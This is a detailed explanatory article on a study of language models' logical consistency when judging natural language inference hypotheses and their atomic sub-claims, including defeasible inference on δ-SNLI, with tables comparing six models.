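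The stronger models have so little room to improve that accuracy barely separates them. GPT-4o-mini is 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-4o, but with 1,000 examples each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be chance. GPT-4o is 3.9 points more consistent, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Srikanth and Rudinger recommend also comparing consistency when models have similar accuracy. Consistency adds less to comparisons of the weaker models, because Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-3.5-turbo rank in the same order on both measures.

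Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that language models "still struggle with logical consistency" despite their high accuracy. Every model scores lower on consistency than on accuracy, with gaps ranging from 0.6 points for GPT-4o to 7.7 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because accuracy depends on one answer per example and consistency depends on several. If a premise entails a hypothesis with three atoms, and a model labels each atom correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, it gets all three right only 0.95³ = 86% of the time. A consistency score in the mid-80s can therefore come from a model whose individual answers are quite reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo's 74.4% is harder to explain this way.

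All six models are less consistent when their verdict on the whole hypothesis is wrong, though the size of the drop varies widely. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are almost equally consistent when they are right, at 89.6% and 89.5%. When they are wrong, GPT-4o is consistent 74.8% of the time and Llama-3-70B only 46.3%. GPT-4o gave only 115 wrong verdicts on whole hypotheses and Llama-3-70B 123, so the last two percentages each have a margin of error of eight or nine points, much smaller than the 28.5-point gap between them.

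Srikanth and Rudinger consider this a strength of GPT-4o, because its answers are consistent even when it is wrong. But it also means that GPT-4o usually repeated its mistake when judging the sub-claims, as the model did with the chess players, which makes disagreement less useful for finding errors.

### Consistency for each label

The next table groups the examples by the model's verdict on the whole hypothesis, whether or not it was correct, and gives the percentage of each group that satisfied the rule for that verdict.

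| Model | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | "Contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8 | 90.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.1 | 81.3 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.0 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.4 | 90.9 | 64.2 |

The three rules differ in how easy they are to satisfy by chance. If a model labelled three atoms at random, its verdicts would satisfy the entailment rule, which requires all three to be entailed, 4% of the time. They would satisfy the neutral rule 26% of the time and the contradiction rule, which requires only one contradicted atom, 70% of the time. Yet GPT-4o, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-3.5-turbo all score lowest on contradiction. For more than a third of the hypotheses that GPT-3.5-turbo called contradictions, it did not label any accepted atom as contradicted by the premise.

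Incomplete atoms could explain some of those failures, but not the ones in the "entailment" column, which are the study's best evidence that the models' own answers conflict. In each of these cases, the model's verdicts were that the premise entails the hypothesis and the hypothesis entails the atom, but that the premise does not entail the atom. This happened for 11% of GPT-4o's "entailment" verdicts and 30% of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

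GPT-3.5-turbo is the least consistent model overall but the second most consistent on "neutral." A model that tends to answer "neutral" about atoms would show this pattern. Its "neutral" verdicts on hypotheses would nearly always pass. Its "entailment" verdicts would fail if it judged even one atom neutral, and its "contradiction" verdicts would often fail because it judged no atom contradicted.

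### Using the atom verdicts alone

Srikanth and Rudinger also tested whether the induced label could replace a model's verdict on the whole hypothesis. The induced label was less accurate than that verdict for all six models. It would have been more accurate if the models judged small claims more reliably than long ones.

The published percentages also allow an estimate of where the difference comes from. GPT-4o's whole verdict was right on 885 of the 1,000 examples, and its atom verdicts agreed with it on 89.6% of these, or about 793. On the other 92 or so, the induced label was wrong. The induced label was right on 819 examples in total, so it was right on about 26 where the whole verdict was wrong. The table gives the same estimate for each model, assuming that the induced labels use only the accepted atoms, as in the formula above.

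| Model | Whole-verdict accuracy (%) | Induced-label accuracy (%) | Right verdicts lost, per 1,000 | Wrong verdicts corrected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 81.3 | 119 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 81.9 | 92 | 26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7 | 84.8 | 92 | 63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.2 | 82.9 | 101 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.2 | 78.9 | 119 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.1 | 74.9 | 161 | 89 |

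GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B lose the same number of right verdicts, but Llama-3-70B corrects more than twice as many wrong ones. Llama-3-70B has the most accurate induced labels of the six models, while GPT-4o-mini falls from first place to fourth. The two Llama models lose the least accuracy overall. Atoms written by Llama-3-8B may suit them better, but this can't be confirmed from the results.

Under the rules for induced labels, a single atom wrongly labelled "contradiction" decides the label for the whole example. Huang found that four small models trained specifically for NLI also lost accuracy with induced labels. The most accurate scored 92.38% on whole hypotheses and 91.65% with induced labels, and the other three lost similar amounts. These losses are much smaller than GPT-4o's 6.6 points, but most of Huang's hypotheses had only one atom, so they had no labels to combine. If the whole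 loss came from the 1,057 hypotheses with two or more atoms, the most accurate model lost about seven points on those.

In the photograph study by Vethiappan and colleagues, which had 17,901 test examples, the same rules corrected 468 wrong verdicts on whole hypotheses but made 644 right ones wrong. The method did worse than judging the hypothesis as a whole when the hypothesis had two or more atoms.

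Srikanth and Rudinger still see a use for induced labels, because these labels show which sub-claim decided the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy is 6.6 points lower with induced labels.

### No rerun on newer models

Srikanth and Rudinger published these results in April 2025. As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the procedure on models from 2025 or 2026. In the study, GPT-4o was far more consistent than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama-3-70B was more consistent than the smaller Llama-3-8B. Current models would therefore probably score higher, but the study gives no basis for estimating how much higher.

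One reason for the gap is that researchers now use other tests. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, write that developers now evaluate large models on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that results on traditional NLI datasets are scarce. They test five small models on three other inference datasets and do not split hypotheses into sub-claims.

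*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) did test consistency on SNLI, but by replacing words. It took a word that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis, such as "girl," and replaced it in both places with another word that fits and leaves the label unchanged. Models labelled the individual variants about as accurately as the originals, but their scores fell sharply when a problem counted as solved only if the model also got most of its variants right. The two general language models tested, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, are also from 2024.

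Vethiappan and colleagues came closest to rerunning the test, using two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. They report accuracy but no consistency score, though their counts put an upper limit on consistency. In 1,112 of the 17,901 examples, only one of the whole verdict and the induced label was right, so the two agreed in at most 94% of them. This limit is not comparable with the scores above because nearly two-thirds of the hypotheses had a single atom.

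Other evidence on newer models comes from different tasks. In the medical assessments in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 98.9% of the logical constraints taken one at a time, but satisfied all ten together in only 89.0% of cases.

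## Do the failures lie in the model or in the test?

When a model's verdicts break a rule, the model may have misjudged the hypothesis or one of its atoms, but the atom may also be badly worded, or the example may have no clearly correct label. Srikanth and Rudinger looked for causes by reading 50 examples on which GPT-4o was inconsistent. They describe five causes but don't count how many examples each one explains.

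All 50 came from examples that GPT-4o had labelled neutral or contradiction. This leaves out the failures that followed an "entailment" verdict, where at least one of the model's answers must be wrong. If GPT-4o answered "entailment" on about 36% of the examples, the share with that reference label, then about 40 of its 121 failures followed such a verdict.

### Five causes of inconsistency

In one example, a man in cycling gear rides a bicycle down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is "The man is riding on the sidewalk." GPT-4o answered "neutral," which is reasonable, since a trail need not be a sidewalk. But it wrongly judged that the hypothesis does not entail the atom "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk," so the test dropped that atom. GPT-4o labelled the other four atoms entailed, since they state only that there is a person, that he is a man, that he is riding, and that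 he is riding on something. A neutral verdict on the hypothesis needs at least one neutral atom, so the test found an inconsistency. GPT-4o's verdicts on the premise were sensible, and its error was in comparing the hypothesis with its own atom.

"The man dances" breaks down into the atoms "there is a person," "the person is a man" and "the person dances." Models sometimes go wrong when the premise mentions a man and the atom uses the more general word "person." This is the model's mistake, because every man is a person.

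Some failures may come from the atoms' unusual phrasing. Sentences like "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich" are very rare in SNLI. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) measures how much unfamiliar wording can matter. Its system splits the premise and hypothesis into short phrases such as "dog chase cat," a small model predicts which phrases entail or contradict each other, and a logic program works out the label. Training the small model to link phrases gave accuracy 11 to 27 points higher than using a model trained only on full sentences. These phrases are more clipped than Srikanth and Rudinger's atoms, so GPT-4o probably loses much less accuracy on the atoms.

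SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so a hypothesis tends to fit its label clearly. An atom contains only part of the hypothesis, so its label can be less clear. A caption about dogs running through a field clearly rules out "The pets are sitting on a couch," but it is less clear whether it rules out "There is a couch."

**Lost reference.** An atom such as "There is a person running" no longer has to be about the girl in the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger give no example from their 50, but a later experiment supports the explanation. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a model on SNLI and swapped the premise and hypothesis in pairs it had correctly labelled as contradictions. The model still predicted contradiction for 79.5% of the swapped pairs and neutral for nearly all the others. They then read 50 pairs that became neutral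 and 50 that stayed contradictions. In 25 of the neutral pairs, the new premise had "The man" or a similar phrase and the new hypothesis had "A man", which could introduce somebody else. Only 8 of the contradictions had this pattern.

### How often was an atom missing?

Srikanth and Rudinger checked 50 random hypotheses and found that the atoms covered all the information in 49. The exception was the hypothesis about a movie in the city. With a sample of 50, the true share of incomplete lists of atoms could be as high as about 10%.

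Their check is also looser than logical completeness. It tests whether every piece of information appears in some atom, so a list can pass even if its atoms do not establish that the juggler is the one performing.

In six of the 50 inconsistent examples, GPT-4o wrongly rejected an atom, leaving the accepted atoms incomplete. In two of those six, Llama-3-8B's original list was also missing an atom. If the same proportion holds for all of GPT-4o's failures on neutral and contradiction verdicts, about ten of its 121 failures involve missing atoms. Excluding those failures would raise its consistency from 87.9% to about 89%.

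Srikanth and Rudinger also report how many examples rely on completeness, meaning that the model either answers "contradiction" or answers "neutral" and labels every accepted atom entailed. The share ranges from 25.5% of examples for Gemma-2-9B to 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of these examples still pass. If the model labels one atom contradicted, a missing atom makes no difference to the contradiction rule.

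### How much could be random slips?

The entailment rule requires a model to get every atom right, so occasional slips add up. GPT-4o was consistent on 88.9% of its "entailment" verdicts, and hypotheses had 3.26 atoms on average. If s is the chance of a slip on any one atom, and slips are independent, then:

(1 − s)^3.26 = 0.889, so s = 1 − 0.889^(1/3.26) ≈ 0.035

An error rate of about 3.5% per atom would therefore be enough to explain the "entailment" column. GPT-4o misjudged 11.5% of whole hypotheses, so it need not be unusually bad at judging atoms to produce these results.

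This calculation is rough. The real rate could be higher because models reject some atoms and so answer fewer questions, and because errors on overlapping atoms tend to occur together. But some of the failures come from a wrong verdict on the hypothesis, with no error on any atom.

Slips on atoms should break the contradiction rule no more often than the same slip rate, because one slip breaks the rule if the premise contradicts exactly one atom, but the model has to slip on both if it contradicts two. The table compares the slip rate with how often the model breaks the rule, in percent.

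| Model | Slips per atom, estimated from "entailment" verdicts | "Contradiction" verdicts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2 | 35.8 |

Every model failed more often than would be expected from slips, and GPT-4o failed about six times as often. Wrongly rejected atoms and wrong verdicts on the whole hypothesis explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap as large as GPT-4o's. Lost reference and weaker signals are more likely explanations, because both make an atom that should be contradicted look neutral.

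### What repeated runs would add

The calculation cannot separate random errors from stable ones. A model that mislabels a different 3.5% of atoms on each run gets the same score as one that always mislabels the same 3.5%. Srikanth and Rudinger report no repeated runs. Asking each question ten or twenty times and taking the most common answer would remove most random errors and leave the stable disagreements.

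Other studies have found that answers vary enough for this to matter:

- Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have given identical output. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.
- In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model repeated a labelling task under identical settings and changed 3% to 7% of its labels.
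- *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes closest to an entailment judgment. A model judged twice whether a conclusion follows from its stated premises, and changed 21 of 200 answers. Of the 52 conclusions it had first accepted, it rejected 15 the second time.
- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, with 50 trials per question. The choice flipped 14% of the time on average. A majority vote over 11 trials cut the expected number of wrong outcomes per 100 questions from about 14 to about 5.

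These rates are as large as the estimated slip rates in the table, so random variation could explain many of the failures on "entailment" verdicts. But the tasks differ, and some are more subjective than judging a caption.

Rewording a prompt can change more answers than rerunning it. In *Historical Backtesting*, agreement between identical runs was 0.90 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to about 0.7 when the prompt was reworded with the same meaning, and below 0.6 when neutral codes replaced the label names but the definitions stayed the same. A sub-claim partly rewords the hypothesis, so some disagreement between their verdicts may come from wording, and rerunning the prompts would not remove it.

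Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, separated random variation from stable inconsistency in a related task. They asked three small open models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite. For instance, the two claims might be that a token is red and that it is blue, when no other colour is possible. The two answers should add up to one. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random to both questions. Its average answers add up to one, although the sum of an individual pair is off by 0.3 on average. Comparing the averages therefore removes the noise. The discrepancy persisted under repeated sampling and was two to ten times larger than the change from an ordinary paraphrase, so random variation alone could not explain it.

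Psychologists have had the same argument about people, who sometimes judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes this to random noise added to otherwise coherent estimates. Such noise can reverse the order of two estimates at most half the time, so it can't by itself explain a judge who ranks the same pair the wrong way round in most repeated trials. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a rival account, in which answers follow from Bayesian inference, fitted language models' judgments better than the noise account did.

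### What counts as neutral?

Some failures may come from unclear labels. In SNLI, a neutral hypothesis is one that "might be" true of the photo. Srikanth and Rudinger's prompt defines neutral more strictly, as a hypothesis whose truth nobody could determine "without further information," but the solved examples in the same prompt follow SNLI's looser standard. A model that applies the loose standard to a hypothesis and the strict one to an atom will be inconsistent, even though each answer is defensible.

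*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) discusses the pair "The woman is cutting a tomato" and "The woman is slicing a tomato." Most people would call this entailment, but a strict reader could call it neutral, because she might be cutting the tomato into squares.

They argue that the neutral label covers two situations. In a "true neutral," the reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction. In a "conflicting neutral," there are strong reasons for both, because the text can be read in two ways. One of their SNLI examples depends on whether two people who embrace face in the same direction, which they do if one hugs the other from behind but not in an ordinary hug.

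Even a clear neutral label is a poor guide to how likely the hypothesis is. Nighojkar and colleagues list two pairs that each got four votes for neutral and one for contradiction. When other people rated how likely the hypotheses were, the claim that a boy in a paddling pool is "cooling off during the summer" scored 0.89, and the claim that a singer on stage is on *American Idol* scored 0.01.

Bowman and colleagues measured how well people agreed on each label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Leaving out pairs without a majority label removes the most disputed hypotheses from the test, but it doesn't remove disputed atoms, because nobody has labelled most of the 3,263 atoms by hand.

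*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that much of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the text. It proposes detecting ambiguous pairs and writing out each reading before anyone assigns a label. Ambiguity is a problem for the consistency test because a model may read the hypothesis one way and the sub-claim another.

Majority labels can even break the rules when every person is consistent. Take an invented premise, "A woman is cutting a tomato in her kitchen at seven in the evening," and the hypothesis "A woman is slicing a tomato for dinner." Five people label the hypothesis and two of its atoms:

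| People | "She is slicing a tomato" | "The tomato is for dinner" | Whole hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Two people | Entailed | Neutral | Neutral |
| Two people | Neutral | Entailed | Neutral |
| Majority | Entailed | Entailed | Neutral |

Each person's labels follow the rules, but the majority labels do not, so a model that had learned to predict the majority answer to every question would fail the consistency test here. Srikanth and Rudinger give no human score for that test, so it is unclear how close to 100% a group of people would come.

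### Sentences that are neither true nor false

The rules assume that in any situation a statement is either true or false. Plural sentences can violate this assumption. Suppose three of five patients improved after taking a drug. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true, because three improved and two did not. Linguists call this a truth-value gap, and adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false.

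Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neither True nor False* that none of the three NLI labels fits such a sentence. The premise neither entails nor contradicts it, and "neutral" suggests missing information when every fact is known. Adding the word "all" removes the problem, since "All the patients improved" is simply false.

This undermines one of the theorems behind the test. "All the patients improved" is true whenever "The patients improved" is true, so it is a valid atom. The premise contradicts the atom but does not make the hypothesis false. A careful judge might therefore label the atom contradicted and the hypothesis neutral, as the nearest option, and so break the neutral rule. The lawn mower example comes close to this. Its atom "There are two people who are men" is false of a father and daughter, but "The people are men" would be neither true nor false.

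Nakshbandi and colleagues tested seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 such scenarios, offering the answers "True," "False" and "Neither." No model answered "Neither" to both the plain sentence and its negation in more than 15% of scenarios. Across the seven, models answered "Neither" to the plain sentence 40% of the time and to its negation 8% of the time. The models were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups where everyone or no one had the property, so they understood the scenarios. When they reasoned step by step and called the plain sentence false, 92% of their explanations first restated it with "all" or a similar word.

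That habit helps a model pass the consistency test, because the model treats the hypothesis and the atom with "all" as the same claim. Gemma-2-9B, also one of Srikanth and Rudinger's six models, instead answered "Neither" to 84% of the plain sentences and "False" to every sentence with "all." If it used "neutral" the way it used "Neither," it would break the neutral rule on most such pairs while giving the answers that linguists consider correct. Nobody has counted how many SNLI hypotheses have this problem. The problem arises only when some but not all members of a group fit the description, so it is probably a minor cause of the failures.

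### Ordinary errors or a failure to combine judgments?

Models may fail because they cannot combine verdicts on sub-claims into a verdict on the whole hypothesis. Alternatively, they may be making ordinary mistakes, and asking several questions per example exposes more of them.

For "entailment" verdicts, the second reading fits well. Blanck and colleagues tested the entailment rule on their SNLI-trained model, with a new full sentence in place of the atom. The model's verdicts followed the rule in 96.8% of 2,975 cases. GPT-4o's verdicts follow it for an estimated 96.5% of individual atoms. The two tests differ, since Blanck and colleagues used ordinary sentences and counted only cases where the model had labelled both starting pairs correctly. Still, most of the gap between 96.8% and GPT-4o's 88.9% comes from asking about three atoms instead of one sentence.

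Blanck and colleagues also suggest that when a model's labels conflict with a logician's expectations, the cause may lie more in the dataset than in the model. Some expected rules hold only under certain definitions of the labels, but the entailment rule holds under all the definitions they consider, so a model that breaks it has made a mistake.

The published scores indicate that in about 92 of GPT-4o's 121 failures, the whole verdict was right and the induced label was wrong. For the other five models, the same was true of 54% to 74% of failures. In most failures, then, the model judged the whole hypothesis correctly but misjudged atoms, rejected them, or read them more literally than intended.

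A less favourable explanation for that pattern is that the model guesses the label of the whole hypothesis from cues in its wording. These cues are strong in SNLI. When Blanck and colleagues trained a version of their model on hypotheses without their premises, it scored about 70 out of 100, compared with about 91 for the full model. Splitting a hypothesis into stilted atoms would remove many of these cues and expose the model's reliance on them. GPT-4o was not trained specifically for SNLI, so it may rely on them less, but the consistency scores cannot rule out this explanation.

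The model answers each question separately and never sees its other answers, so the test does not directly measure how it combines judgments. An inconsistent result shows that the model did not compute its verdict on the whole hypothesis from its atom verdicts by the rules, but it was not instructed to do so. A direct test would show the model its own atom verdicts and ask it to label the whole hypothesis. If it still answered "entailment" after labelling an atom neutral, the fault would lie in how it combines judgments.

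Explaining the contradiction failures takes a different experiment, because they are too common to be slips and the atoms themselves may be at fault. Researchers could reword each atom to keep its link to the premise, as in "The girl is running." If GPT-4o's 20.8% failure rate then fell to near its slip rate, most of those failures would have come from the atoms' wording.

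## What happens when new evidence strengthens or weakens only some sub-claims?

A neutral premise leaves a hypothesis open, but a further fact can make the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, people sitting around a rectangular table may be having a work meeting, but that becomes less likely if they are toddlers. Logicians call this reasoning defeasible, because new evidence can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable before. By contrast, if a premise strictly entails a hypothesis, no further fact compatible with the premise can undo the entailment.

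In defeasible inference, a model reads a premise, a hypothesis and a third sentence called the update, then decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more likely (a strengthener) or less likely (a weakener). An update often bears on only part of the hypothesis. It can support one sub-claim, count against another and be irrelevant to a third, and the strict rules for combining labels do not cover such cases.

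### The δ-SNLI dataset

Rudinger and others introduced the task in 2020 with the δ-NLI dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger use δ-SNLI, the part that extends SNLI. It starts from pairs that SNLI labels neutral. Online workers wrote updates for each pair, some to strengthen the hypothesis and some to weaken it. The updates could address any part of the hypothesis but could not contradict the premise. The test set has 1,837 examples, half of them strengtheners, built on only 203 hypotheses, so each hypothesis has about nine updates.

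The label records the effect that the writer of the update intended, which other people do not always see. Human accuracy on the task is 83.6%. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, judged 20 updates without seeing their labels and agreed with 17 of the labels. Of the other three updates, two seemed to have no effect and one seemed to point the other way.

### An update that supports only some atoms

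In one of Srikanth and Rudinger's examples, the premise describes a green trash truck in the road and a person sweeping the sidewalk. The hypothesis is "The garbage man sweeps up where the can spilled." The update, "The person is wearing a city uniform," strengthens the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger rate the update's effect on each atomic sub-claim from -2 (strongly weakens) to +2 (strongly strengthens), with 0 for no effect.

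| Atom | Effect of the uniform |
|---|---|
| The person is a garbage man. | +2 |
| The person is sweeping up a spill. | +2 |
| The can has spilled. | +1 |
| There is a can. | 0 |

A uniform is good evidence about the person's job, and so about why the person is sweeping, but it has no bearing on whether there is a can. Srikanth and Rudinger explain the less obvious label, the one for the spilled can, by saying that a worker in city uniform is slightly more likely to turn up where something has spilled.

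Here every atom with a nonzero label points the same way as the whole. Other examples are mixed:

| Update | Hypothesis | Atom labels | Sum | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is wearing a city uniform. | The garbage man sweeps up where the can spilled. | +2, +2, +1, 0 | +5 | Strengthens |
| The bike chain is dragging on the ground. | A man broke his new bike. | +2, -1 | +1 | Strengthens |
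| The man has taken his first strike against the granite. | A man is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. | -1, +1, 0 | 0 | Weakens |
| The woman is wearing a janitor's uniform. | The woman has an important meeting today in the building. | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Weakens |

New evidence can strengthen one sub-claim and weaken another. A dragging chain suggests that the man broke the bike, but also that the bike is not new. Similarly, a sculptor's first strike supports the claim that he is working on a sculpture but counts against the claim that he is trying to finish it. The strike weakens the hypothesis as a whole, even though the labels for the two sub-claims cancel out, because someone who has only just begun is not finishing.

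The last row has a different explanation. The writer of the update assumed that janitors do not have important meetings. Srikanth and Rudinger gave every atom a 0 because they chose not to repeat that stereotype in their labels.

### Why no formula gives the overall label

Adding up the labels fails for the sculptor, and a more complex formula would fail too, because the same atom labels can go with opposite overall labels. A modified version of the earlier umbrella example also shows this. Its premise is "An older woman and a younger woman are walking through a park," and its hypothesis, "Both women are carrying umbrellas," has one atom for each woman.

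- If the update is "Heavy rain is falling," both atoms become much more likely, and so does the hypothesis.
- If the update is "Exactly one of the women is carrying an umbrella," both atoms again become much more likely. Few people take an umbrella to the park, and now each woman has about an even chance of being the one who did. But the hypothesis is now impossible.

Both updates strongly strengthen both sub-claims. One strengthens the hypothesis and the other rules it out, so no formula based only on the sub-claim labels can give the right verdict on the hypothesis in both cases.

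Strict logic still partly applies, because an update that makes a valid atom false also makes the hypothesis false, whatever it does to the other atoms. If no valid atom becomes false, the reader has to weigh the direction and size of each effect. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

No formula derives the label for a whole hypothesis from the labels for its atoms, so a model could label an update as strengthening every atom but weakening the whole without breaking any rule. Researchers cannot just check the model's answers against one another, as they can in ordinary NLI, so Srikanth and Rudinger needed a reference label for every atom.

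### Labelling 4,079 atom problems

Llama-3-8B again wrote the atoms. A model trained on NLI data then removed those that the hypothesis does not entail. It also removed those that the premise already entails, since an update would add little information about them. One of the two researchers checked the remaining atoms and found 95.7% valid. An outside annotator checked a sample of 100, and their chance-corrected agreement with the researcher was 0.82.

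Of the 1,837 examples, 1,761 had at least one valid atom left. Pairing each example's atoms with its update gives 4,079 atom problems, or 2.3 per example. One researcher rated all of them from -2 to +2. The outside annotator rated 100, and the two sets of ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.79, where 1 means two people ranked the items identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The agreement is good, but most of the reference labels come from one person.

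The updates strengthen 46.0% of the atoms, weaken 31.4% and have no effect on 22.6%. The full examples divide evenly between strengtheners and weakeners, so weakeners must either affect fewer atoms than strengtheners do or push fewer of them in the intended direction. That makes sense for a hypothesis that needs all its parts to be true, because a writer can undermine it by attacking one part but supports it better by strengthening several.

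In 70 examples, no sub-claim had a label in the same direction as the label for the whole hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger examined all 70 and found that 28 were missing a sub-claim. In most of the other 42, the original example had a flaw, such as the stereotype about the janitor.

### Critical atoms

Some atoms matter more than others to the overall effect. Misjudging the uniform's effect on "There is a can" is a small mistake compared with missing its effect on "The person is a garbage man", which is the point of the update. Srikanth and Rudinger define an example's critical atom as the one with the strongest label in the direction of the overall label. If several atoms tie, as two do in the garbage man example, all of them are critical. About two-thirds of the examples have one critical atom, and nearly a quarter have two.

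Critical atoms correspond to what linguists call the question under discussion, the question that a sentence serves to answer at that point in a conversation. One hypothesis can answer several questions, and each update picks one out. Srikanth and Rudinger use the hypothesis "A man in an orange vest stands on a dock":

| Update | Critical atom | Question under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The vest is made from purple yarn. | The vest that the person wears is orange. | What color is the vest that the man is wearing? |
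| His folded legs rest on the ground. | The person stands. | What is the man doing on the dock? |
| The man smiles while on his boat. | The person is on a dock. | Where is the man? |

All three updates weaken the hypothesis, but each tests different knowledge. A model needs to know about colours to judge the update about purple yarn, and how people sit to judge the one about folded legs. The critical atom therefore shows which knowledge an example tests, which the overall label does not.

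### Results on whole hypotheses and atoms

Srikanth and Rudinger showed ten solved examples to the six language models from their SNLI test, then asked them whether each update made the hypothesis more or less likely. When asking about atoms, they added a third option, "none." They also tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two smaller models they trained on δ-SNLI. Every update in that dataset has an effect, so they scored these two models only on atoms that the update affects. The figures are percentages.

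| Model | Full examples | Critical atoms | All atoms | Full example right when critical atoms are right | Full example right when critical atoms are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 83.5 | 77.2 | 96.5 | 75.5 |
| DeBERTa | 91.1 | 91.5 | 87.4 (affected atoms only) | 95.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.0 | 81.9 | 73.8 | 93.6 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 87.8 | 83.4 (affected atoms only) | 94.0 | 44.9 |
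| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 93.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.3 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 91.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.5 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 91.8 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.1 | 77.0 | 65.3 | 90.9 | 45.9 |

GPT-4o matches the labels on full examples better than people do, but its accuracy falls by 15 points on atoms. Srikanth and Rudinger suggest that an update's effects on several atoms add up, which makes the full example easier to judge than its individual atoms. They also think models handle strong, direct effects better than weak or indirect ones, which would explain the higher scores on critical atoms.

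The extra answer option probably accounts for much of the drop in accuracy from full examples to atoms. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on full examples and 33% on atoms. The third option also requires a model to distinguish a weak effect from no effect, which is difficult. Nearly half of the atoms are close to that boundary, with 22.6% labelled 0 and 25.7% labelled -1 or +1.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which never had to make that choice, lost only about four points on atoms. If GPT-4o were as accurate as DeBERTa on the atoms that an update affects, its overall score of 77.2% would mean that it recognised only about 42% of the atoms that an update doesn't affect.

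Critical atoms avoid part of this difficulty because, by definition, an update affects them. "None" is therefore always wrong for them, and a model that often gives that answer will do relatively badly on them. Gemma-2-9B shows this pattern, beating Llama-3-8B by three points across all atoms but trailing it by five on critical ones.

The newer evidence on δ-SNLI covers only whole hypotheses. Jhang asked models how likely a hypothesis was before and after an update. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol moved its estimate in the labelled direction 83% of the time, moved it in the opposite direction 9% of the time, and left it unchanged otherwise. When it changed its estimate, it agreed with the label about nine times in ten, close to GPT-4o's accuracy when forced to choose. When Jhang presented the same update as something that "someone said," moves in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

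### Right about the whole, wrong about the part that matters

When GPT-4o misjudged a critical atom, it still labelled the full example correctly 75.5% of the time. The published percentages imply that it misjudged a critical atom in about 19% of examples, so both happened in about 14% of the test set. Srikanth and Rudinger say that results like this cast doubt on the robustness of the models' reasoning. If the uniform matters because it suggests a garbage man, a model that misses that link should have trouble judging the full example.

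GPT-4o's error rate on full examples rises from 3.5% when it gets the critical atoms right to 24.5% when it gets them wrong. If the two kinds of error were independent, the rate would be 7.4% in both cases. Surprisingly, GPT-4o is still right on 75.5% of the examples where it gets the critical atoms wrong, about 25 points more than a coin flip would achieve.

When a model gets a critical sub-claim wrong but the overall answer right, other sub-claims may sometimes have supported that answer. For example, a model might see no link between the uniform and the person's job, but still recognise that someone in uniform is probably sweeping up a spill. It would then have a good reason for its answer.

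Support from other atoms cannot be the full explanation, because 33.9% of examples have only one valid atom. Srikanth and Rudinger do not report the 75.5% figure separately for those examples. If it stayed near 75% there, support from other atoms could not be the main cause, but if it fell to about 50%, that explanation would be much more plausible.

Another possibility is that the two prompts set different thresholds. The model has to answer "more" or "less" on a full example, so even a slight leaning decides its answer, but with the same leaning on an atom it can answer "none," which counts as an error. Both answers could come from one consistent view of the evidence. RoBERTa and DeBERTa could not answer "none," and they were right on only 44.9% and 55.5% of full examples after getting a critical atom wrong. They also scored almost the same on critical atoms as on full examples.

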